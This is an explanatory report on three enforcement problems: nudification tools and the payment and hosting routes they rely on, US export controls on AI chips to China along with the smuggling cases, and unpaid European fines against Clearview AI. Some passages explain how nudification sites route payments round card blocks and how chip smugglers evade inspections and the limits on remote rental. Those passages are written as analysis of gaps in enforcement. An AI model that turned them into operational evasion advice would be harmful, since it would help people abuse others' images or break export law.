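A week after the letter, AI Forensics updated the web page for its study, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), to describe a prototype that automatically finds Spaces capable of making such images. The prototype does not refute the company's statement, because testing each tool is easier than filtering every request. But it does suggest that Hugging Face could find these Spaces itself, without waiting for journalists to send it links.

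WIRED reported that some pages promoting nudification services disappeared after it contacted the company, though WIRED could not tell whether its questions were the reason. Hugging Face responded similarly to a different problem in November 2026, after Nvidia bought it. It removed one model marketed for cyberattacks but left many others online, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. Hugging Face now has a stronger reason to act on reports of nudification tools, because a host that knowingly leaves a banned tool online can lose its protection from prosecution in Britain.

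### The market for dedicated sites

Dedicated nudification sites sell a simpler product than Civitai did, because a customer only has to upload a photo. The first few pictures are often free. In 2025 the researcher Santiago Lakatos led a study of 85 such sites for the publication Indicator. The researchers reviewed each site by hand, inspected source code and used data from outside services. Together the sites averaged 18.5 million visitors a month and may have earned up to $36m a year. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 53 let customers sign in with a Google account.

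*Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), covers 181 sites that ISD researchers found in March 2026. It also cites a 2023 investigation by the research company Graphika.

| Study | Sites | Visitors per month | Average per site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphika, 2023 | 34 | 24 million | 710,000 |
| Lakatos, 2025 | 85 | 18.5 million | 220,000 |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue, 2026 | 181 | 40.1 million | 220,000 |

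These totals are a poor measure of growth because each study chose its sites differently. ISD, for example, included face-swapping sites and general image editors that lacked safeguards. Adding up each site's visitors also counts a person five times if they use five sites.

A later count by Indicator (2025) is more useful because it covers leading sites over time. Ten of them together received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. Clothoff, one of the best known, had 1.98 million visits to its main address, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. Civitai changed its rules during those months, but demand for the dedicated sites did not fall.

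#### How the sites get paid

A customer who pays by card on a nudification site may be buying cryptocurrency. ISD examined 28 sites closely and found that some card checkouts passed through a cryptocurrency intermediary, which makes it harder for payment companies to identify the site and cut it off. Lakatos found sites that took card payments through services such as PayPal and Coinbase, either directly or through an intermediary called Luxury Fintech. ISD found references to Stripe on 25 of its 181 sites and to PayPal on 20. It did not check whether those payment options worked, and it found no evidence that the companies knew about them.

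At least four of the 28 sites accepted Telegram Stars, a currency bought through Apple's or Google's app store and spent inside the messaging app Telegram. Both stores prohibit apps that make nude images without consent, yet they process purchases of Stars that customers can spend on making such images. Another site advertised earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month for "dealers" who would take customers' money through their own Venmo, Revolut or similar accounts and pass it on. If a card company blocks one of these routes, the others remain open.

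#### Shared suppliers

Many of the sites rely on the same suppliers. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages and protects sites from attack, served 104 of the 181, and another 28 used the hosting company Vercel. ISD concludes that a few decisions by these companies could disrupt much of the market, but that operators can move quickly to other providers, so the companies would have to act together and keep doing so.

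Many sites also appear to share an operator. ISD compared details such as browser-tab icons and identified at least 12 groups of related sites among the 28 it examined closely. An operator who loses one web address may have another ready. One of the busiest businesses had registrations in England and Belize and placed its terms of service under Estonian law, which would complicate a police investigation or a lawsuit.

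App stores seem to have been more effective. In March 2026 ISD easily found nudification apps in Apple's and Google's stores, but by June the same searches no longer brought them up. The stores may have been responding to the coming bans, or to the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group that had already drawn attention to the apps.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, publicly committed to act against advertisements for nudification tools, but they kept appearing. Indicator found more than 25,000 on Meta's platforms in 2025. ISD's traffic data suggest that removing them would have a limited effect. Display advertising and social media together accounted for about 6% of visits to the ten largest sites, while unpaid search results accounted for 25% and direct visits for 52%. Some direct visitors may have first learned of the site from an advertisement, but search engines still look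 like the better place to intervene.

### Why Civitai gave way

Civitai depended on card payments. Although it had planned to accept cryptocurrency and bank transfers within about a week, it deleted the AI models depicting real people to keep negotiating with card processors, so it evidently did not expect the alternatives to replace cards. Customers of a nudification site have more reason to tolerate an awkward checkout, because mainstream image generators block the images they want.

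Unlike a site that sells only nudification, Civitai had a lawful business to protect. If about 15% of its adapters imitated real people, it could delete them all and keep the rest.

404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* describes an earlier dispute over Civitai's image generator, which relied on outside computing power. After new filters blocked sexual images, a notice on the site soon said that there was a potential new computing supplier and that such images could be back the next day. Card processors were harder to replace, because even the specialist ones demanded concessions before they would talk.

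Civitai was easier to bargain with because its identity was public. A payment company could see what the site hosted, tell it what to change and check the result. But the owners of 144 of the 181 sites in ISD's survey had hidden their names in the public register of web addresses. If a processor closes one of these owners' accounts, the owner may be able to open another under a different company name.

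Investors may also have pushed Civitai in this direction, but its notices do not mention them. Concern about reputation may not have been enough, since Hugging Face left many of the same models online even though it was also well known and had Google, Amazon and Nvidia as investors. The clearest difference between the two cases is that the reports on the re-uploads to Hugging Face do not mention any threat from a payment company.

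### Lawful content and the lack of an appeal

Payment companies can also suppress lawful content, and the people affected may have no way to appeal. 404 Media describes payment processors as the "ultimate arbiter" of what people can easily publish online. Civitai's April rules covered fictional scenes, such as hypnosis, that laws against deepfakes do not address, and its May policy went further than any law it cited. Two of the models that reappeared on Hugging Face imitated Vladimir Putin, whom people might well want to satirize. A satirist could argue in court that the work was lawful, but the makers of these models had no comparable hearing. Civitai could not stop its processor from ending service a day early.

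Defenders of the payment companies can reply that a narrower rule had already failed. Civitai had restricted sexual images of real people on its pages, but users could download an adapter that looked harmless and make such images on their own computers. The same file can produce an image of Putin giving a speech or one of him naked, and neither Civitai nor its payment processor can see which a user makes. The people depicted could ask Civitai to remove their likeness, but only after someone had published it. Civitai said it was working with partners on ways to verify consent, which might eventually let some of the models return.

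This reply is convincing for models of real people. It does not justify rules against fictional fetishes, which protect no identifiable person, or withdrawing service without warning. Better procedures would help with abrupt withdrawals. Patreon's *Q4 2025 policy updates, now finalized with your input* (2026) describes how the membership platform showed creators its draft rules on adult work and harassment, took comments for several months, then published the final version. A payment company could likewise publish its standards, give a merchant reasons and a deadline, and let someone other than the original decision-maker review the case. Civitai eventually regained card payments, but only by finding another payment company.

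## The US ban on advanced chips for China

US law makes it a crime to export an advanced AI chip, or a server containing one, to China without a government licence. Wilful violators can face up to 20 years in prison. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and decides who gets a licence.

The ban still applies after a chip has left the United States. Someone who ships a server from Malaysia to China needs the same licence as an exporter in California. The ban also covers chips that foreign factories make with American technology, including those that TSMC makes for Nvidia in Taiwan.

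American prosecutors can seldom reach the final buyer. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, notes that selling controlled chips is legal inside China, where dealers offer them on online marketplaces. The ban therefore depends on companies outside China, such as server makers, resellers and data centres, most of which have lawful business to lose.

### From shipped chips to rented ones

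BIS first restricted AI chips by their technical characteristics in October 2022, and it tightened and widened the limits a year later. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with them. China imported almost $18bn worth of H20s after their introduction in 2024. In April 2025 BIS began to require a licence for the H20 as well. The US government lifted that restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

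In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a much broader rule that would have created a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the confusion this caused, since the abandoned rule had also restated some older guidance. By April 2026, Epoch AI judged that the controls had loosened on paper, though the effect on lawful shipments was uncertain.

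The Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the ban again on 19 November 2026. Until then, a Chinese company could generally rent Nvidia chips in a data centre abroad, such as one in Malaysia, as long as it was not on a sanctions list and did not use them for a forbidden purpose. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows the centre will supply a significant amount of computing power to Chinese companies. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The same rule applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo.

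"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. BIS calculates this by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800, and the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. That is a small cluster for companies that train leading models. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the computing power of linked data centres, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by dividing one customer's work among them.

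A data centre that takes on Chinese customers later must get a licence itself, even if it played no part in the original export. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted from their declared route or destination. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can.

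### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It measures computing power in 8-bit operations per second and counts the newer B200 as about two and a half H100s.

The study estimates the same quantity twice, once from each end of the smuggling route. Both estimates use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and records the range of results.

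Epoch AI's diversion estimate begins with public allegations that about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, left lawful supply chains. Epoch AI reduces this figure because some allegations may be false or exaggerated and some chips may never have reached China. It then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators and journalists have found about 25% of diverted chips, with a 90% interval of 10% to 80% (a footnote puts the upper end at 60%).

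Nobody has measured that detection rate. Epoch AI based it partly on estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). The rate has a large effect on the result. The diversion method produces a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, which at a 25% detection rate means that investigators or journalists found roughly 130,000 that actually reached China. If those were 10% of the total, the total would be 1.3 million, and if they were 80%, it would be about 165,000.

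The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. In the summer of 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to have the chips. Following an earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, Epoch AI assumes that there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The resulting total ranges from fewer than 8,000 chips to 1.8 million. Epoch AI assumes that 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, and it scales up the total to include the rest. Its median estimate for 2024 and 2025 together is 700,000 H100-equivalents.

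Epoch AI then averages the two sets of simulations, giving more weight to the diversion set. This narrows the range, which is justified only if the errors in the two methods are largely unrelated. But the methods share some evidence, because several reports describe the same chips leaving lawful channels and reaching Chinese dealers.

An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. This is within Epoch AI's interval, but it provides little independent support because both estimates build on CNAS's work.

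At Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's computing power. The study's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from lawful imports and domestic production, so the smuggled share would be about 19% at the bottom of the interval and 57% at the top. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### The cases that prosecutors have brought

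The largest indictment concerns servers from Supermicro (Super Micro Computer), a California manufacturer. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged its co-founder, Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, and two others with conspiring to divert about $2.5bn worth of technology to China. The alleged scheme began around 2024 and used a company in South-East Asia to hide the Chinese customers, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026). One defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October. Liaw denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). The third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Supermicro is not a defendant and said it had cooperated.

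Another large case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation, and Megaspeed denies the allegations. The roughly 50,000 missing chips may not all be in China, and under Epoch AI's model, it is possible that none are.

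| Case | Chips | H100-equivalents | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | About 80,000 | 141,000 | Criminal charges; one guilty plea |
| Megaspeed | About 50,000 missing | 111,000 | Criminal investigation |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | Plea deal |
| ALX Solutions | About 1,600 | 1,600 | Criminal charges |
| Janford Realtor | 400 | 126 | Criminal charges |

The first two cases account for almost 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations, so a mistake about either would change the total far more than the discovery of several small smuggling rings. The Supermicro indictment specifies only $510m worth of servers that reached China, in April and May 2025, although prosecutors say the intermediary company sent most of its purchases there.

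The two cases may also overlap. On 8 December 2026 prosecutors charged another man, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, with joining the conspiracy. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the defendants acted partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Epoch AI had treated the two cases as separate in April, so if some of the same servers appear in both, its list counts them twice.

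Smaller cases tend to involve outsiders who try to buy from an unsuspecting supplier. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes three people who allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company and planned to ship them through Thailand. A careful salesperson might stop such a buyer. The Supermicro case is more worrying for a system that relies on suppliers, because prosecutors accuse one of the manufacturer's founders.

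Prosecution is also slow. An agency with the power to stop shipments can act before it has evidence that would convince a jury. BIS had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the intermediary company long before the charges became public.

### How the ban enters contracts

A company can break the rules without intending to help China. "Knowledge" in US export law includes being aware that something is very likely, and officials can infer that awareness from a company's deliberate failure to check. A seller that asks no questions about a suspicious order is therefore at risk, so chip and server makers ask their customers for information and write the answers into contracts.

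Before a sale, the seller checks the buyer and its owners against government lists. The buyer also signs an end-use statement, declaring who will use the chips and where, and promising not to send them on to a forbidden destination. If the buyer is a reseller, the manufacturer can use a flow-down clause to require it to get the same promises from its own customers. After delivery, the manufacturer may send inspectors. Epoch AI cites a broker whose $120m order for a Chinese appliance company was large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia.

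The November rule raises the standard by requiring exporters and data centres to investigate direct and indirect ownership by people in the embargoed countries. This can be difficult. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Megaspeed had a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia added a condition for neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. They will have to run Fleet Intelligence, free software that verifies the identity and location of their chips, so that BIS can audit them. Nvidia introduced the software in 2025, and it covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Even if those were all B200s, their computing power would equal only about 1% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, judging by Epoch AI's figures.

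### One server's route

A server with eight B200 chips costs roughly $250,000 at the average price in the Supermicro case, about $31,000 per chip. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so the server might sell for $375,000 to $500,000 in China. A smuggler could make $125,000 or more on it, before paying for shipping and bribes.

Nvidia sells the chips to the server manufacturer, a large company it knows well. But Nvidia may depend on the manufacturer for information about the final customer. If someone inside the manufacturer is working with the smugglers, that information may be false.

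The manufacturer then sells the server to a reseller in Malaysia. The reseller provides the address of a data centre and signs an end-use statement. If the reseller is a properly registered company with no record of wrongdoing, a search of government lists finds nothing. Megaspeed, for example, was not on the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, the Entity List, when Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Before November 2026 the sale needed no licence, so no official had to review it. A licensing officer must now review it unless the US exemption applies, but will see many of the same documents.

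An inspector can check the serial numbers when the server arrives at the data centre. *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the prosecutors' March announcement as republished by the Maryland agency MCAC, alleges that the defendants used false documents and "staged dummy servers" to mislead inspectors. Even if the servers are real, an inspection only confirms that they are there on the day of the visit, and the reseller could remove them a month later and sell them to a broker.

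In the Supermicro case, workers allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes before they went to China, according to People Daily's *3 charged in the US with smuggling AI chips into China*. Other smugglers do less to hide their shipments. C4ADS used trade data to find 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4m, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The information existed, but nobody had used it to stop the shipments. Malaysia is one of the five countries in the November rule but India is not, so some of this trade could move to India.

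Fleet Intelligence might reveal the move to China if it was still running. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best. This is enough to distinguish Kuala Lumpur from Shanghai, but not two warehouses in the same city. A smuggler could also disconnect the server before moving it. The loss of reports would be a warning, but servers also go offline for repairs, so someone would have to find out why. The requirement also applies only to neoclouds, so a smuggler could buy through another kind of company.

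Finally, suppose that the server never leaves Malaysia and the data centre rents it to a Chinese developer. The server would pass every inspection and location check. Only the data centre can tell who is using it, but the customer may be a Singaporean company whose Chinese parent is hard to trace. A customer could also claim to be training a recommender system, which the rule exempts, when it is training a language model. Or it could rent fewer than 760 H100s from each of several unconnected providers, though training one large model across them would be slow and awkward.

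### What the ban achieved

Nvidia's H20 chip is the clearest evidence that the ban changed what a developer made. No prosecution was needed, because Nvidia wanted to keep selling to China and so designed a chip that it could sell there without a licence.

The weaker H20 was an expensive way to buy computing power. The $18bn China spent on H20s bought the equivalent of about 220,000 H100s, at roughly $82,000 each. The H100s in one of Epoch AI's smuggling cases cost about $25,000 each before the smugglers' markup, so even at double that price, a smuggled H100 would have been cheaper for the same amount of computing. This comparison somewhat understates the H20's value, because its fast memory makes it better at running finished models than its arithmetic speed suggests. The limits that led to the H20 therefore also gave Chinese companies a reason to smuggle.

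The 2025 ban on the H20 strengthened that incentive. The Financial Times reported that smugglers sold more than $1bn worth of chips in China between April and July. Epoch AI estimates that these chips, many of them B200s, amounted to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. That is similar to the earlier rate of H20 imports, which averaged around 14,000 H100-equivalents a month if they began in early 2024. Some of the smuggled chips would have come anyway, but the figures suggest that a considerable share replaced H20s.

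Some of Nvidia's lost sales are due to China's own restrictions, which kept H20 sales from resuming when the United States allowed exports again in July 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has often argued that restricting American suppliers gives Chinese rivals such as Huawei a protected home market. The ban does give Chinese buyers a reason to turn to Huawei, but China's restrictions on the H20 suggest that its government was willing to protect that market itself. It is hard to say how much of the growth in Chinese chips the ban caused, because we don't know how much the government would have protected the market without it.

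The overall effect on China's computing power is also uncertain. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had around 8% or 9% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. It would probably have had more if its companies could have bought freely from Nvidia. But that percentage excludes chips rented abroad, which may be a large part of what Chinese developers use. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott cited reports that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to develop models faster (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

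Before November 2026, much of that renting was lawful, and Chinese companies had little need to smuggle servers they could use in Malaysia. The new rule could therefore reduce remote use but increase smuggling. It will also burden lawful customers. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a Malaysian hub, supported additional safeguards but worried about "vilifying an entire region". *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports his complaint that customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance. A supplier may over-comply by turning away a small Malaysian customer whose business doesn't justify the paperwork.

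### Why Nvidia changed its terms

Nvidia announced the Fleet Intelligence requirement 11 days after the November rule took effect and one day before House investigators questioned Huang. He had resigned in mid-November after acknowledging a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. The two Huangs are not related, and China denies that she was involved in espionage. The board reinstated him less than two weeks later, after President Trump intervened.

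The rule explains some of the changes. Nvidia said it was applying the new restrictions on remote access worldwide, as the rule required. The rule also gave customers a reason to accept location checks, because many now need licences. Rudometkin said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to use it helped customers get approval. Nvidia's requirement exempts American cloud companies, as does the licence requirement for the five countries.

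But the software shows where a chip is, not who is renting it, so it does little about the remote access that the new rule was mainly meant to control. It deals with smuggling, which was already illegal when Nvidia introduced the software in 2025. Nvidia could have made it compulsory then, and political scrutiny better explains why it waited until the day before the interview. *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* (Hanson, 2026) found that Huang's written statement to the Senate listed the software, a new board committee and two new executive posts, but dropped an earlier assurance that Nvidia had complied with all export laws. Huang also conceded in the statement that "no company alone can stop smuggling". *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he told the hearing he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia's chips into China.

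The rule and the scrutiny are hard to separate because the same scandal seems to have hastened both. BIS released the rule days after Huang resigned, as an "interim final rule", which let it skip the usual public consultation beforehand. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the Commerce Department as rushing. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The Treasury secretary had publicly blamed the commerce secretary for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner.

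Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed before the November rule and the scandal over Huang. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and that Nvidia blocked further sales in June. BIS had not sent an "is informed" letter, its formal notice that a company needs a licence to supply a particular customer. The request for records alone may have prompted Nvidia to stop. But Huang told House investigators that he did not know or could not recall why the sales had stopped, so the main evidence for this explanation is the timing.

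## Clearview AI and its European customers

Clearview AI, a New York company, sells searches of a database of faces, which it built by copying photographs from the internet without asking the people in them. Regulators in five European countries fined it a total of about €105m between 2022 and 2024, and it has apparently paid none of that. Unlike Nvidia, which is subject to the government that wrote the chip ban, Clearview has no operations in the countries that fined it. It also has no known customers in Europe, although police in Britain, Sweden and Finland once tried the service.

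### How the service works

Clearview's crawlers, programs that visit web pages automatically, collect pictures of faces from public websites, including social media. According to the British Upper Tribunal's ruling in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), software then converts each face into a set of numbers, called facial vectors, and stores them with the picture. When a customer uploads a photograph, the software lists the pictures with the most similar vectors.

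The customer gets small copies of the matching pictures, with links to the pages where they appeared, according to the *Monetary Penalty Notice* (2022) from the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator. Clearview does not tell the customer who the person is, but those pages may reveal the person's name, location and activities.

Clearview's clients, some of them private companies, work in law enforcement or national security. Clearview once said on its website that its database held 3 billion images, and by May 2022 it said more than 10 billion. The Upper Tribunal put the figure at "tens of billions" in 2025.

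### The European fines

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data and sets stricter conditions for biometric data, which includes facial vectors. Britain kept nearly the same law after leaving the EU. The regulators' orders would effectively ban Clearview's database in its present form, although the GDPR does not ban face recognition. The table draws on Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* for Italy, Greece and France, and on the EDPB, the board of EU data protection regulators, for the Netherlands.

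| Country | Date of fine | Amount | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20m | Delete Italians' data |
| UK | May 2022 | £7,552,800 (about €9m) | Delete UK residents' data |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20m | Delete residents' data |
| France | October 2022 and May 2023 | €20m, then €5.2m | Stop collecting data and delete it within two months |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5m | End the violations, or face further penalties |

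France's regulator issued its order in December 2021 and later fined Clearview twice for disobeying it. Austria's regulator told Clearview to delete one complainant's data but imposed no fine or general ban, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview has a regulatory friend in Austria but a cold shoulder*.

### Why nobody has collected the money

Regulators have published their decisions but little about whether Clearview has paid its fines, so the best evidence comes from journalists. The Greek newsroom Solomon (2025), which investigated the fines with Italy's IrpiMedia, found that Clearview had "yet to pay a single euro". Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* confirms that the Italian fine was unpaid and that Italians' data was still on the company's servers. The British fine differs because Clearview is still appealing against it.

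A regulator can usually collect a fine from a company's bank accounts or property in the regulator's own country. Clearview seems to have neither in Europe, so a European regulator needs help from an American court, but US state laws on recognising foreign money judgments generally exclude fines. Guido Scorza, then on the board of the Italian authority, complained that no international convention covered the problem. He hoped the US Federal Trade Commission would officially notify Clearview of the fine, after which an American judge might order the company to cooperate.

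Clearview did not formally object to the Dutch decision and so lost the right to appeal. Its chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, nevertheless called it "unlawful, devoid of due process and is unenforceable", as Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog Over ‘Illegal Database’* (2024) reports. The decision has not been enforced so far.

Some Europeans have therefore turned their attention to Clearview's managers. Aleid Wolfsen, the chair of the Dutch authority, said it would investigate whether it could hold them personally liable. Computable's *AP toont tanden in acties tegen Uber en Clearview* (2024) says the authority was considering this step if it could not collect the fines.

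The Austrian privacy group noyb went further on 28 October 2025 and filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its executives. PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail* gives the legal basis as section 63 of Austria's Data Protection Act, which makes some breaches of the GDPR a crime. Despite that headline, noyb has only asked prosecutors to act, and there is no sign yet that they have charged anyone. A conviction could lead to a prison sentence, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). Even if the United States refused to extradite the executives, they might have to avoid travelling to Europe.

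### The British appeal

Clearview ignored the Dutch procedure but has fought the British fine for more than four years. UK data protection law covers a foreign company if its use of data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the regulator, ruled for Clearview. It accepted that Clearview's only clients were law enforcement and security agencies outside the UK and EU, and their contractors. The tribunal concluded that the law did not cover work for such clients, as DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025) explains.

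The Upper Tribunal overturned that decision on 6 October 2025. It ruled that a company can monitor people by automatically collecting and sorting their data for later profiling, even if no human is watching. The law also covers a company whose use of data relates to monitoring by somebody else, such as a police force that searches the database. Having foreign governments as clients does not exempt a private company.

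Clearview then went to the Court of Appeal, which heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes three disputed points: whether Clearview itself monitors people, whether its work relates to its customers' monitoring, and whether serving foreign states exempts it. Privacy International, a campaign group that intervened, argues that Clearview must lose if the judges decide the first point against it. No judgment appears to have been issued yet.

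Even if Clearview loses, it won't have to pay immediately. The case would go back to the First-tier Tribunal, which still has to decide whether the fine and the deletion order were justified (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025). After that, the British regulator would face the same difficulty as the Italian one. Skelly's *ICO's Appeal in Clearview AI Case Upheld* (2025) points to this gap in enforcement against companies without UK assets.

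The deletion order may worry Clearview more than the fine. The company argues that such an order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). Clearview has a reason to exaggerate, but the claim is plausible. In 2020 it told the regulator that it could not say how many images of UK residents it held. If it cannot tell which images show UK residents, it cannot delete only those.

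### The police forces that tried it

Swedish police used Clearview from autumn 2019 until 3 March 2020. Six people in the national operations department used the app, five of them in real investigations, and so did officers in southern Sweden. They were trying to identify children in suspected sexual abuse cases and unknown people in surveillance of organised crime.

After press reports in February 2020, the Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an investigation. The police force's own data protection officer recommended that managers tell staff the app was not allowed. The police later told a court that staff stopped using it at once.

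IMY fined the police SEK 2.5m, about €250,000, in February 2021. IMY's *Police unlawfully used facial recognition app* says the force also had to train its staff, inform the people whose pictures it had uploaded (where secrecy rules allowed), and try to get the pictures erased.

The police appealed against the fine, arguing that a few of their roughly 33,000 employees had tested a free app without telling their managers. They also said that officers had cropped the pictures to hide the context from outsiders, and that this reduced the risk to the people shown. The administrative court, Förvaltningsrätten i Stockholm (2021), upheld the fine that September. It found that the force was responsible even though it had neither supplied nor approved the app. The force's guidelines gave no specific advice on face recognition, and nobody could establish what happened to the uploaded pictures.

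In a similar case in Finland, four members of a police unit dealing with child sexual exploitation made about 120 searches during a free trial of Clearview, according to the AI Incident Database's *Government of Finland*. The EDPB's *Finnish SA* (2021) records that the police reported the trial to the regulator in April 2021, more than a year after it took place, and received a reprimand that September. In Britain, five law enforcement bodies made about 721 searches in a trial that ended before 2021.

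Free trials let officers avoid the usual checks on a purchase. A police force normally needs a budget and a contract to buy software, so a lawyer may review the purchase before anyone uploads a picture. The Swedish police said they had made no legal assessment because the organisation did not know about the app. A ban that depends on procurement staff can fail if the supplier gives the product away.

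When the Dutch regulator fined Clearview in 2024, it also warned Dutch organisations that using the service was illegal. No Dutch customer is known to have cancelled because of the warning, but Clearview may no longer have had any customers in the country.

### Why Clearview has no European customers

Clearview had little European business to close. Its known use in Britain, Sweden and Finland consisted of trials, and Biometric Update reports that the company never fully launched in Europe. By 2022 the British regulator was satisfied that Clearview was not serving customers in the UK, and in 2023 the First-tier Tribunal found that it was not serving customers in the UK or the EU.

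The known trials ended before any of the decisions, so the fines did not cause this withdrawal. Data protection law may still have caused it. In Sweden, an internal officer responsible for applying that law acted before the regulator had punished anyone. Press coverage also contributed, because the officer learned from it what colleagues were doing.

Lack of demand is a less likely explanation. After the British fine, Clearview's then chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said it broke his heart that the company had been "unable to assist" British police who made urgent requests. Sophos' *Clearview AI image-scraping face recognition service hit with €20m fine in France* quotes the statement with evident scepticism. Ton-That wanted to present the regulator as an obstacle to solving crimes, so his account is weak evidence of how many requests there were, but it suggests that Clearview was turning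 away customers it wanted to serve.

In its own explanations, Clearview mostly argues that European law does not apply to it. It has said that it is not subject to the GDPR because it has no physical presence in the EU. A European office or customer would weaken that argument, so Clearview has a reason to stay out of Europe. It won its first British appeal partly because all its clients were outside Britain.

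Unpaid fines may also keep a company out of a market, even if nobody can collect them, because they make a return expensive. CPO Magazine describes Clearview's fines as a growing barrier to setting up business in the EU. If Clearview opened an office in Paris, French officials would have something to seize, and they might also be able to intercept payments from French customers. The EU fines add up to €95.7m. A European business earning a profit of €5m a year (an invented figure) would take about 19 years to pay them off.

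### Sales in the United States

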